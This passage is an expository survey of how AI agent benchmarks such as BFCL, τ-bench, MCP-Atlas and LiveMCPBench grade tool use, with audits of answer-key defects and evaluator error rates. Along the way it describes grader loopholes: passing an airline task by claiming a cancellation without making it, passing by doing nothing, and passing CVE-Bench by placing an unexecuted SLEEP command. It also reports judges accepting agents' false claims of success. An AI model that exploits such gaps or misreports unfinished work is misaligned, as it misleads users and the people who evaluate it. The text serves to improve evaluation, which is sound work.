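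In the largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditing agent reported a major issue in 25.7 percent of all tasks and in 20.6 percent of the 3,337 tasks that involve agents or tool use. They define a major issue as one that makes the task unsolvable, but they also count wrong answer keys, which leave the task solvable but cause correct answers to be graded as wrong.

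These percentages are counts of what the auditor reported, and auditors make mistakes. Several studies compared automated reports with defects that people had identified:

| Audit | Compared with | Known defects found | Reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Maintainers' fixes to Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67% | 58% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 71% | 57% |
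| Buchanan and colleagues | Manual review of 34 Harbor-Index tasks | — | 86% |
| Tu and colleagues, five models | Experts' corrections to BIXBench | 83% | — |

The Terminal-Bench figures in the last column are probably too low, because a report can be right even if the maintainers haven't fixed the defect. When Wang and colleagues reviewed some of their unmatched reports by hand, 73 percent were correct. The second row isn't an independent test, since the audit helped to produce the repairs. Missed defects also lower the estimated rate, while false alarms raise it. The estimate of one defective task in five is therefore rough for tool-use benchmarks, but the true share is unlikely to be negligible.

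### Replaying the reference solution

A simpler check is to run the reference solution and see whether it passes. Terminal-Bench has a command, `/oracle`, that builds a task's environment from scratch, runs the known solution and applies the tests. AgentAbstain's software runs the reference calls for each solvable task one by one in the live environment and rejects the task if any call fails.

Replay, which means running a task's solution again, is most useful for finding tasks that broke after release. Some of the cheaper models that Buchanan and colleagues tried as auditors agreed poorly about which tasks had this defect, scoring 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replay showed which tasks had it, because every one of these defects stopped the solution from working.

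Other defects survive a replay:

| Defect | Result of the replay |
|---|---|
| A software package has disappeared | Fails, which exposes the defect |
| The request involves a past date, and the tool checks dates | Fails, which exposes the defect |
| The answer key cancels a ticket that the policy protects, and the tool allows it | Passes |
| The answer key names the wrong passenger | Passes |
| The tests reject other valid solutions | Passes |

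The wrong passenger goes unnoticed because replaying the answer key only compares it with itself. To catch such errors, designers need a solver that works from the request without access to the key. For an airline task, this program could read the booking, apply the policy as coded rules, and work out what the final database should contain. A human reviewer would then check any task where the solver and the key disagree. The solver could be wrong too, but it is unlikely to repeat a typing error in the key.

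An unsolvable task has no reference solution to replay. AgentAbstain's software first checks that the intended obstacle is in place, for instance that a necessary tool is gone. Then a second language model, from a different company than the model that wrote the task, searches for a way to complete it. Three people reviewed 100 of the resulting task pairs and rated 94, 96 and 98 of them well designed. Designers could also run strong agents on the unsolvable tasks and read every episode in which one seems to succeed, because a single real success would show that the task is solvable.

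## Grading by fixed rules: matching calls and final states

A good agent may not follow a task's reference solution exactly, even when that solution is correct. It might look up an extra record or book a different flight that suits the customer just as well. The evaluator has to decide which differences matter. In fixed-rule grading, an ordinary program does this by comparing the agent's calls, or the state they leave behind, with a recorded answer.

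### Matching a call to an answer key

BFCL's single-turn categories mostly grade the text of a call without running it, which let Patil and colleagues expand the benchmark to thousands of functions. A checker parses the call into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code with the function's name at the root and its arguments as branches. It then compares the tree with an answer key. Meta's toolkit for language-model applications includes a copy of this checker, Llama Stack's *BFCL_v3*, in which a call has to meet six conditions:

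1. The function's name is correct.
2. Every required argument is present.
3. Every argument appears in both the schema and the answer key.
4. Every value has the type given in the schema, except that a whole number can stand in for a decimal.
5. Every value is on the answer key's list of accepted values for that argument.
6. No argument in the answer key is missing, unless the key marks it as one the model can omit.

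The key for the triangle function marks its optional `unit` argument in this way.

When the checker compares text, it ignores capitalization, spaces and seven punctuation marks, so "April 1, 2024" matches "april 1 2024". It therefore also treats the version numbers "1.12" and "11.2" as identical if the model passes them as text.

The question about the loaded die shows how the conditions work. In this format, its answer key would be:

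```json
{"calc_binomial_probability": {"n": [20], "k": [5], "p": [0.6]}}
```

Here are three calls a model might write:

```text
A  calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
B  calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=1/6)
C  calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)
```

| | Call A | Call B | Call C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Arguments present and expected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
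| Types | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accepted values | Yes | No, `p` is wrong | No, `k` and `p` differ from the key |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Result if run | 0.0013 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |

Call B doesn't account for the remark about the die, so it should fail. The checker rejects Call C even though it is correct, which is a false fail. Exactly five sixes in 20 rolls means exactly 15 rolls that aren't sixes, and each roll has a 40 percent chance of not being a six.

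If the designer added 15 and 0.4 to the accepted values, the key would also accept `k=15` with `p=0.6`, and `k=5` with `p=0.4`, because it lists values for each argument separately. Both calls return about 0.075, which is wrong. To accept call C without these errors, the key would have to list whole calls.

Another remedy is to run the call and compare results. *APIGen* (2024) describes BFCL as using both methods, and the item in Inspect Evals comes from the part that runs the calls. Comparing results would accept call C unless rounding changed the last decimal place. But this method requires working code for every function, and a wrong call can return the right result. If no flights leave Paris for Rome on Monday or Tuesday, a search for the wrong day returns the same empty list as a search for the right one.

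Some requests, such as asking for the weather in Rome and in Oslo, need several independent calls. According to *bfcl guide*, BFCL accepts these parallel calls in any order. The checker has to pair each reference call with a different call from the model, and any extra call counts as an error.

The parser also affects which answers pass. In Llama Stack's copy, `p=3/5` passes because the parser evaluates the fraction. But `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)`, which would run correctly in Python, fails because the parser discards values that have no argument name. On irrelevance items, where the model should make no call, the checker counts any text it can't parse as no call, so a call to an irrelevant function passes if it is missing a closing bracket.

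*CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of function calls in conversation, still requires function names and numbers to match exactly, but scores text arguments with AlignScore, which uses a language model to measure how well two passages agree. This suits the body of an email, which a model can word in many ways. It works less well for a booking number passed as text, because a single wrong character makes the call useless.

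### BFCL's check after every turn

BFCL's multi-turn categories run the calls in simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, describe the checker in detail. For each user turn, it runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if it meets two conditions:

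- The two copies have the same public state. The checker skips internal variables, such as the file system's current folder.
- Everything the reference calls returned in this turn also appears among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

If the reference solution includes a call in a turn and the model makes none, the turn fails. A conversation passes only if every turn passes.

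The condition on results requires the agent to follow part of the reference path. Suppose the user asks the agent to move `report.txt` into the `archive` folder, and the reference solution lists the folder's contents before moving the file. An agent that moves the file without listing the contents leaves the services in the same state, but fails because it never received the listing. The listing was unnecessary if the user had named both the file and the folder. The condition is still useful because many requests only ask for information and leave no change in the state to compare.

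Checking after every turn also determines when the agent must act. If the user asks for a flight in one turn and travel insurance in the next, an agent that buys both together fails the first turn. So does an agent that asks for confirmation before paying, because the user's next line is scripted in advance and doesn't answer the question. In BFCL's basic multi-turn category, 322 of the 734 reference turns contain a call that Kovalenko and Redchych class as destructive, and the reference solutions never ask before making one. They count a call as destructive if its effect is irreversible or affects someone besides the user, as when it erases a file, sends a message or books a flight.

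To measure the effect, they added a scripted user who answers such questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score over the four multi-turn categories rose from 49.1 to 53.5 percent. The scripted user replied in 101 of the 800 conversations, and 29 of those 101 passed, compared with 11 of the same conversations under the normal rules. The seven open models in the test showed no clear gain. Some rarely asked questions, and others asked but didn't reliably act on the answers.

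The checker is otherwise lenient. It doesn't penalize extra calls as long as the compared state still matches, so an agent can read the same inbox four times, or delete a file and recreate it. The code includes a check on the order of the calls, but the developers have disabled it.

### Comparing databases in τ-bench

τ-bench ignores the path and grades two results of the conversation. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

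> *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

where each factor is 0 or 1. For *r*<sub>action</sub>, the evaluator takes a fresh copy of the original database, replays the reference actions on it, and compares the outcome with the database the agent left behind. The two must be identical. For *r*<sub>output</sub>, certain strings have to appear in the agent's messages to the customer.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she also wants to know what each would save. The task records one reference action, which returns the bottle and refunds a particular credit card, and two required strings, "54.04" and "41.64".

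The agent can look up anything and word its messages freely. It passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and its messages contain both amounts. It fails if it returns the bottle without mentioning the 41.64, or if it quotes both amounts but refunds a different card.

This rule is fair only if the task has one correct final database. If the customer's script didn't say which card to use, the simulated customer might choose different cards in different runs, and a faultless agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft task, read the conversations, and revised the script until they found no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task with a low success rate. When they read 40 failed GPT-4o episodes, they still traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's script.

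The scripts give customers a ranked list of preferences that settles every choice, which few real customers have. The benchmark therefore can't test how an agent handles a customer who would be happy with several outcomes.

### Checks that each task selects

τ-bench applies the same two checks to every task. In τ²-bench, each task lists the checks that count towards its verdict in a field called `reward_basis`, and the agent has to pass all of them. *Tau-Bench*, an independent introduction to the benchmarks, lists five types:

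| Check | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Database | The final database matches the one the reference actions produce |
| Communication | The agent's messages contain the required strings |
| Action | The agent made the specified calls |
| Environment assertion | A stated condition holds in the environment at the end |
| Natural-language assertion | A judge model agrees that a statement about the conversation is true |

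The airline and retail tasks keep τ-bench's combination of database and communication checks, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes. EvalScope reproduces one of the airline tasks from τ³-bench, in which a customer wants to cancel a reservation after the 24-hour limit and insists that an exception applies. Its grading instructions are short:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reference actions | None |
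| Required strings | None |
| Natural-language assertion | The agent should refuse to cancel |
| Reward basis | Database and communication checks |

The list of reference actions is empty, so the database must stay as it was. The task has no required strings, so the communication check always passes. The assertion about refusing describes what the designers wanted, but it isn't in the reward basis, so it can't affect the verdict. An agent that tells the customer "Your reservation is cancelled" without calling any function passes this task.

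The telecom tasks need a different approach because the agent and the customer can often repair a phone in more than one way. Barres and colleagues generate these tasks with a program that combines small, separately checkable faults. According to *Tau3 Bench*, a website for browsing the benchmark's tasks, the program inspects the broken phone and works out which calls would repair it. The agent makes some of these calls, and the customer makes others, such as rebooting the phone. An environment assertion then checks the result, for example that mobile data works again. The assertion still holds if the customer reboots the phone an extra time.

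Some of the generated faults can't be repaired, so the agent should transfer the customer to a human. The phone's final state is the same whether the agent does this correctly or does nothing. For these tasks, the program adds an action check for a call to `transfer_to_human_agents`.

Assertions check only the conditions written into them, so they miss errors elsewhere. If the only condition is that mobile data works on one line, an agent can pass even if it mistakenly suspends the customer's other line. Comparing whole databases would expose that error.

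### Comparing changes instead of whole states

Agent-Diff combines assertions with a ban on everything else. Its evaluator records the data in the simulated service before and after the episode and lists every row that the agent added, deleted or changed. Pysklo and colleagues then check this list against the task's assertions. One task in Box, a file-storage service, asks the agent to delete a misfiled document and tag the correct copy. It has two assertions:

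- The list of deletions contains the misfiled document.
- The list of updates contains the correct copy, with the new tag.

Each assertion can specify exact values, parts of a text, and the number of rows that should match. The task also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update, which differs on every run. The agent scores zero if it makes any other change that no assertion covers, such as renaming a folder while correctly deleting and tagging files.

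Pysklo and colleagues present this as an advance on τ-bench, which they say checks only the target state and misses unrelated changes. Under the rule Yao and colleagues give for τ-bench, however, the final databases must be identical, so any unrelated change causes a fail. Agent-Diff's advance is that it can accept more than one final state. An assertion can require a meeting on Saturday evening without fixing its exact title, whereas a comparison of whole databases needs one recorded value for every field.

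Agent-Diff reports a pass rate and a main score. The pass rate counts only tasks in which the agent met every assertion. The main score also gives partial credit, so an agent that meets eight of a task's ten assertions earns eight points out of ten if it causes no side effects. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same main score, 74.9 and 73.8, but Grok passed 52 percent of the tasks and Gemini passed 67 percent. A company whose staff can finish a half-done job might prefer the main score, but one that runs agents unattended needs the pass rate.

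### Grading the airline customer

The rules can give different grades in the τ-bench case where an airline customer wants to change a basic economy ticket and then decides to cancel it. Suppose the reference solution reads the reservation and cancels it. Call matching requires exactly those two calls, in either order. The whole-database rule compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces. The state-difference rule requires one changed reservation, now cancelled, and no other changes.

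The last two rows of the table change the task. The customer now accepts the agent's offer to rebook, and any economy flight to San Francisco that morning will do. The reference solution books the 8:00 flight. The state-difference rule now also requires one new reservation for a flight to San Francisco that morning, but its designer forgot to specify the cabin.

| What the agent does | Call matching | Whole database | State difference | Should it pass? |
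|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reservation, then cancels it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Also reads the customer's profile | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Cancels the reservation, then reads it | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| Also cancels another of the customer's trips | Fail | Fail | Fail | No |
| Cancels and rebooks in economy at 9:00 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Cancels and rebooks in business class at 8:00 | Fail | Fail | Pass | No |

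Call matching rejects the harmless lookup of the customer's profile, while the two state-based rules accept it. BFCL's multi-turn checker doesn't penalize extra calls, so it would accept the lookup too.

The whole-database rule gives the 9:00 flight a false fail because the flight differs from the one in the reference, even though the customer is satisfied. The state-difference rule correctly passes it. But the state-difference rule gives the business-class ticket, which the whole-database rule correctly fails, a false pass because the new reservation meets every condition the rule's designer wrote down. Adding the cabin to the assertion would fix this, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

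All three rules pass the agent that cancels the reservation before reading it, even though that agent was guessing that the customer was within the 24-hour limit. A rule that required a read before every write would fail this agent. Kovalenko and Redchych considered such a rule for BFCL but rejected it, because BFCL's users often state every value the agent needs and the reference solutions write without reading first.

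### Strict rules and lenient ones

Let *C* be the set of episodes in which the agent completed the task and *A* the set that the evaluator accepts. The evaluator's errors are then:

> false fails = episodes in *C* but not in *A*
>
> false passes = episodes in *A* but not in *C*

Adding a requirement can only shrink *A*, the set of accepted outcomes. This may remove false passes, but it may also create false fails. When a task has several right answers, requiring more detail usually excludes some of them. Dropping a requirement or accepting another outcome can only enlarge *A*, which may remove false fails but also let wrong answers pass.

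Reducing false passes doesn't always increase false fails, or the reverse. A new requirement causes no false fails if every correct episode meets it. For example, if the customer asked for economy, a check on the cabin excludes only wrong bookings. Accepting another outcome causes no false passes if that outcome is correct, as with the 9:00 flight. But it is hard to know what all the correct episodes have in common, because designers usually have only one to look at, the reference solution.

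CAREFUL-Bench shows how hard it can be to tell what a stricter rule has achieved. Kovalenko and Redchych regraded BFCL's multi-turn conversations and failed any that contained a repeated change or a destructive call missing from the reference solution. On the basic category, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model trained for function calling, fell from 77.0 to 62.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 71.5 to 69.0 percent and took the lead, but the order of the 11 open models hardly changed.

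The conversations that failed under the new rule had all passed BFCL's own check, so the state it compares was correct despite the extra calls. Whether they deserved to fail depends on the call. Deleting a file and recreating it is a risk most users wouldn't want an agent to take. But the rule treats any extra destructive call as unrequested, even if it belongs to a valid alternative solution, and some calls are only arguably destructive. Two human annotators didn't label the command that overwrites a file's contents as destructive, while two language models did. Claude Haiku 5.5 made between 70 and 201 unrequested destructive calls, depending on whose labels the researchers used. Llama-xLAM's score on the basic category dropped by at least 14 points with every set of labels, so that result doesn't depend on the disputed cases.

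A designer can also change *C* by rewriting the task. The scripts in τ-bench do this when they specify a payment card or a preference, so that only one outcome is correct. Asking for "the cheapest economy flight" instead of "a morning flight" has the same effect, provided that no two flights tie for the lowest price. This is often the easiest way to make a strict rule fair, but it removes ambiguity that a real agent would face.

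### Three requirements for comparing states

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues sets three requirements for benchmarks that grade a final state.

**The recorded answer should include every state that a successful agent could reach.** Otherwise, the grader will fail agents that find a different solution. For example, an agent that has to attack a website may have several ways to do damage, and the evaluator should look for all of them. A task with only one correct outcome meets this requirement automatically.

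**The comparison should cover the parts of the environment that should stay the same as well as those that should change.** An evaluator that checks only the reservation the agent was asked to cancel would miss a second, mistaken cancellation. τ-bench meets this requirement by comparing whole databases, and Agent-Diff by rejecting unexplained changes. BFCL's multi-turn checker meets it only in part, since it skips internal variables. If an agent ends a turn in the wrong folder, the checker detects the mistake only if a later call exposes it.

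**The correct state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by a trivial or random change.** The airline tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database fail this requirement, because an agent can pass them by doing nothing. Agent-Diff avoids the problem by requiring changes to the data in every task, but it therefore can't test whether an agent knows when to leave the data alone.

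A state check can also fail because it tests a proxy for the result. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, includes an attack that makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The attack works only if the database executes the `SLEEP` command, but the evaluator just looked for that command in the database's log. An agent could therefore pass by putting it in a part of the query that never ran, and Zhu and colleagues found that this had inflated scores by 32.5 percent.

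### Why use fixed rules at all

Human graders could recognise the 9:00 flight as a good answer without any of these rules. Yao and colleagues concede that agents can solve the same task in very different ways, and that judging them often takes people. They chose rules because human judgments are subjective and noisy, while comparing databases is fast and objective. Rules also let people do the careful work once, when they write the tasks, instead of repeating it to grade every new model.

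Fixed rules also make errors easier to trace, because a researcher can read the rule and find the field on which an episode failed. They make new grading software easy to test against the old. Before Kovalenko and Redchych applied their stricter rules to saved BFCL runs, they confirmed that their software reproduced BFCL's results on all 800 reference solutions.

But a fixed rule can be consistently wrong. According to EvalScope, the τ³-bench release corrected more than 75 expected actions. Until then, the evaluator had applied the faulty versions to every model. The software that reads a model's output can introduce the same kind of error. In the CAREFUL-Bench tests, Phi-4-mini scored 0 percent in all four categories because BFCL's decoder for that model found no calls in its output. The score doesn't show whether the model failed to make calls or wrote them in a form the decoder doesn't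 recognise.

A fixed rule doesn't make scores repeatable, because a model's output can vary between runs. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran the same open models under two conditions that turned out to make no difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed, depending on the model.

Fixed rules work best on data with a definite structure, but much of what an agent does is conversation. Even detecting whether an agent has asked a question is difficult. An earlier detector by Kovalenko and Redchych searched for words such as "should", and wrongly flagged "the file should arrive shortly" as a question. Their newer one searches for question marks and explicit requests for confirmation, and counted 143 turns in which Claude Haiku 5.5 asked a question instead of acting. When they limited the search to the last sentence of each message, the count fell to 16, because the model usually added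 a closing remark after its question.

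## Grading by text matching and by model judges

Some tasks can't be graded by comparing data with an answer key. When a customer asks why a ticket can't be refunded, the agent's explanation changes nothing in the booking system, whether it is right or wrong. An agent asked for a report on the day's news may save a file, but no answer key can specify its contents in advance, because the news changes and can be summarised well in many ways. To grade these tasks, the evaluator has to examine what the agent wrote, either by matching the text against a recorded answer or by using a model judge, which is a language model that returns a verdict.

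### Exact and substring matching

Exact matching requires the agent's answer to equal the recorded one, while substring matching only requires the recorded text to appear somewhere in the answer. For example, if a customer asks what two flights cost and the answer key contains "708", the correct reply "The total is $708" passes substring matching but fails exact matching.

| Agent's answer | Exact match | Substring match | Should it pass? |
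|---|---|---|---|
| 708 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| The two flights cost $708 in total. | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| They cost seven hundred and eight dollars. | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| They cost $1,110. Your reference is 77081. | Fail | Pass | No |

Exact matching works for a bare number or code, but it rejects correct longer answers that are worded differently from the reference. Substring matching allows extra words but doesn't check their meaning. In the τ-bench retail task about the water bottle, an agent that swapped the two savings amounts it has to quote would misinform the customer and still pass the substring check.

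Vaghasiya and colleagues found a false fail in τ²-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly gave the total as $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state, but it failed because its messages didn't contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer was cancelling. The answer key was wrong, and a model judge using the same key might well have failed the agent too. But reviewers have little chance of noticing the mistake when the key is a bare number that doesn't show which flights it covers.

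Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often such false fails occur. They took 150 episodes that five benchmarks had marked as failures, all from agents that operate websites and desktop software through the screen. Two language models reviewed every episode, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. From these reviews, they concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3 percent) were wrong. In 16 cases the evaluator had rejected a correct result, and in seven the task was broken.

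WebArena had the highest rate of evaluator errors. Five of its 23 failures (21.7 percent) were correct answers that its string matching had rejected. In one, the agent had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book. WorkArena, which checks fields in business records, had no wrong verdicts in 24 episodes. But OSWorld, which also checks state, rejected eight valid solutions in 57 episodes, so these results don't prove that state checks are more reliable than string matching.

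The WebArena figure is imprecise because it rests on only 23 episodes, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 42 percent. The reviewers also found the verdicts hard to judge. Agreement between the two human groups was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though their set deliberately included the disputed cases. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit gives no estimate of false passes.

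### LiveMCPBench's two steps

A model judge can accept any wording, but it needs a definition of success. In Mo and colleagues' method, people or a language model first write key points, the subtasks an agent must complete to succeed. The judge then reads the request, the key points, the tool descriptions and the record of the episode, and returns "success" or "failure". Mo and colleagues instruct the judge to fail an agent that supplies information from memory instead of from a tool.

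One task asks for a PDF report, with a word cloud, on trends in the reading app WeChat Reading. Mo and colleagues show two lists of key points for the task, one written by people and one by the model DeepSeek-V3, and consider them similar. But one list restates the request (make a PDF, name it correctly, save it in the right folder), while the other describes a particular method, in which the agent writes a Word document and converts it to PDF. A judge that applied the latter list literally would fail an agent that created the PDF directly.

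DeepSeek-V3 is also the judge that Mo and colleagues recommend. It agreed with human reviewers on 79 percent of the episodes from two Claude models. In 45 percent of its errors, the judge accepted the agent's mistaken assumption that the agent had finished the task or obtained some information. In one case, the agent created the required file without finding the information that belonged in it. The judge passed the episode because the record showed a file being created, and no part of the evaluator opened the file.

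Adding judges didn't improve agreement with people. On Claude Sonnet 4's episodes, a majority vote of ten models agreed with people 78 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Changing the judge affected the scores more than the ranking. When Qwen2.5-72B regraded the episodes of all 12 agents, no agent moved more than two places, but their scores fell by 1 to 13 points. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

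### MCP-Atlas's factual claims

Bandi and colleagues use a judge that scores the agent's answer against each factual claim separately, with about five claims per task. The answer gets 1 point for fulfilling a claim, 0.5 for partly fulfilling it and 0 for not fulfilling it, and it passes if the average is at least 0.75.

One task asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, and for the start date and locality of the company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. It has five claims:

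1. The paper has a certain title.
2. Its abstract has a certain text.
3. Three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15 percent.
4. The three campaigns started on certain dates.
5. One campaign was national and two were international.

An agent that gave everything except the localities would score 4 out of 5, or 0.8, and pass, even though the user asked for them. An agent that missed the tie and described only one of the three campaigns would probably earn at most half a point on each of the last three claims, so it would score at most 0.7 and fail.

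The ranking of two models can depend on the threshold. If an average of 0.5 were enough, GPT-5.5 would pass 90.2 percent of the tasks and Muse Spark 89.6 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, GPT-5.5 would drop to 56.4 percent and Muse Spark to 71.2 percent. GPT-5.5 evidently gives many answers that are mostly right but incomplete.

Grading against separate claims makes it harder for a fluent but empty answer to score well. But the judge sees only the claim and the answer, so an agent that guesses a fact correctly gets the same credit as one that looked it up. The judge's instructions also include no penalty for false statements that no claim covers.

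Bandi and colleagues had three models judge all 20 agents. Each agent's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth, depending on the judge, so the researchers advise readers not to treat small gaps near the top of the ranking as differences in ability.

### The audit of 496 episodes

Vaghasiya and colleagues audited both fixed rules and model judges. Three experts read the full record of each episode, including tool outputs and state changes, and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. The review took 89 hours, or nearly 11 minutes per episode.

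| Benchmark | Main method | Agent's model | Episodes | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database and text checks | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL V4 | Call and state matching | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge, claim by claim | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge, whole episode | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
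| Total | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Neither fixed rules nor model judges were consistently more accurate. With the same agent, BFCL's fixed rules produced more errors than MCP-Atlas's judge but fewer than LiveMCPBench's. A score can be off by less than the error rate because false passes and false fails partly cancel out. On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 errors were false fails and three were false passes, so the agent's official score was only about 4.5 points too low.

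In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The recorded final database was the same as the original and no rule required a return, so the agent passed. The false fails came from database comparisons and text checks that rejected completed requests, as in the $708 case.

For BFCL, the experts examined 50 multi-turn tasks more closely, of which the agent had officially failed 25. The evaluator recorded 20 of these failures as mismatches between the final state and the reference, and five as turns with no response. Some of the 20 mismatches were errors in which the agent had skipped a required action, but others were differences that didn't matter to the user, such as a punctuation mark. In some episodes, the run also ended before the agent could correct a mistake.

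Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute the problems in the two benchmarks with model judges to criteria that changed between runs, judges that accepted unsupported claims of success, and grading based only on the final answer.

The error rates have several weaknesses as general estimates. Each rate comes from a single agent, and τ²-bench was tested with a different one, so its low rate could partly reflect the agent. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the three experts disagreed before settling on a verdict. They also list the flight example under τ²-bench's retail domain, although flights belong to its airline domain, so it's not entirely clear what the first row covers. They propose their own benchmark, which gives them an interest in finding faults in existing ones. These weaknesses don't account for the individual errors, which readers can check against the details of each case.

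### Running LiveMCPBench 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9 percent (55 tasks) to 76.8 percent (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two single runs of one agent could therefore easily differ by 10 points, and a gap of 15 would not be extraordinary. Many gaps between neighbouring models on LiveMCPBench's leaderboard are smaller than that.

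The variation is about as large as independent chance alone could produce. If every task had the same 69.4 percent chance of passing on each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and it would be lower if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points therefore suggests either that very few tasks had a predictable verdict or that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as an unavailable online service.

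The reruns can't show how much of this came from the judge, because the agent started afresh each time and may have done better in some runs. To isolate the judge's effect, the researchers would have to save one set of episodes and grade it repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with new ones.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also departed from the setup that Mo and colleagues recommend by using the default scorer in OpenBench, a package for running benchmarks. This scorer has a language model write new key points on every run and uses the human-written steps only if that fails. Its default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with people about 75 percent of the time in the tests by Mo and colleagues, slightly less often than DeepSeek-V3. The 19-point range therefore describes a common way of running LiveMCPBench, and scores might vary less with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and fixed key points.

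### Testing the judge in MCP-Atlas

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) isolated MCP-Atlas's judge by giving it prepared answers to 500 tasks, so the agent could not add variation. It also set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

| Answer given to the judge | Correct result | Tasks with a different result |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Every claim fulfilled | 25 |
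| The same answer twice | The same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Pass | 47 |
| Numbers 4 percent off | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers 6 percent off | Fail | 40 |

The judge changed its verdict on 72 of the 500 tasks, or about one in seven, even though the input was the same. If a changed verdict were as likely to be a new pass as a new fail, 72 changes would typically move the total by about eight tasks, or 1.7 percentage points, which is compatible with the modest differences between judges that Bandi and colleagues found. A leaderboard can therefore look stable even when many individual verdicts are not. The instability matters more to a developer who reads individual failures to find out what went wrong, or who trains a model on the verdicts. These answers were prepared for the test, so the rate for real agents' answers could be different.

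The last two rows test a rule in the judge's instructions that counts a number as correct if it is within 5 percent of the claimed value. The judge often misapplied this rule, both accepting numbers outside the range and rejecting numbers within it, partly because the instructions are inconsistent. Under them, percentages may also differ by one point, and scientific measurements may need more precision. If the claimed engagement rate is 15 percent, an answer of 15.9 percent is 6 percent off, so it fails the first rule but passes the one-point rule. A judge could also reasonably reject an answer of 3.12 tied campaigns, since a count should be a whole number. Some of the results that Zhang and colleagues count as errors may therefore be defensible.

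A language model is a poor choice for this numerical comparison. The designer could set a tolerance for each numerical claim, have the judge extract the number from the answer, and use a program to check it consistently against that tolerance.

### State checks first, then a judge

Vaghasiya et al. and Zhang et al. both recommend using an ordinary program to check everything the environment records, and other methods only for what the state can't show. Zhang et al. argue that an agent can easily write "the booking is canceled" without cancelling it, while the database shows whether it did. If the database and the conversation disagree, the grade should therefore follow the database.

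Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a τ²-bench task in which a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity. The agent asks for the customer's date of birth and address, then calls a function that logs the verification. They removed that call from an otherwise successful episode, so it failed under the official rules. They then graded it with two evaluators that language models had written. One searched the messages for the date of birth and words such as "verify", found both, and passed the episode. The other came from Veritas, their system for generating evaluators, whose instructions give priority to the state. It looked for a new verification record in the database, found none, and failed the episode.

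This case shows how the rule can help, but the evidence for its average effect is weak. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of Veritas's instructions that contains the rule, chance-corrected agreement with τ²-bench's official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.73. When they ran another system twice with the same setup, its two scores differed by 0.08, so the drop could be noise.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built the same principle into Tool-Veritas, a benchmark unrelated to Veritas. After each turn, a program checks facts such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. If any required check fails, the task fails. A judge then assesses things like whether the agent explained itself adequately, but it can't overturn a failed check. If a tool call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records first-time successes separately from repaired ones.

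Six models attempted 70 tasks, and Tool-Veritas agreed with the expert verdict in 401 of the 420 episodes, or 95.5 percent. All 19 errors were false fails. Agreement on the four audited benchmarks was lower, from about 69 to 90 percent, but the comparison isn't controlled because Tool-Veritas had different tasks and mostly different agents. Its designers could also choose tasks whose results are easy for a program to check. A fair test would apply both kinds of evaluator to the same saved episodes and compare the verdicts with those of experts who didn't know which evaluator had produced which verdict.

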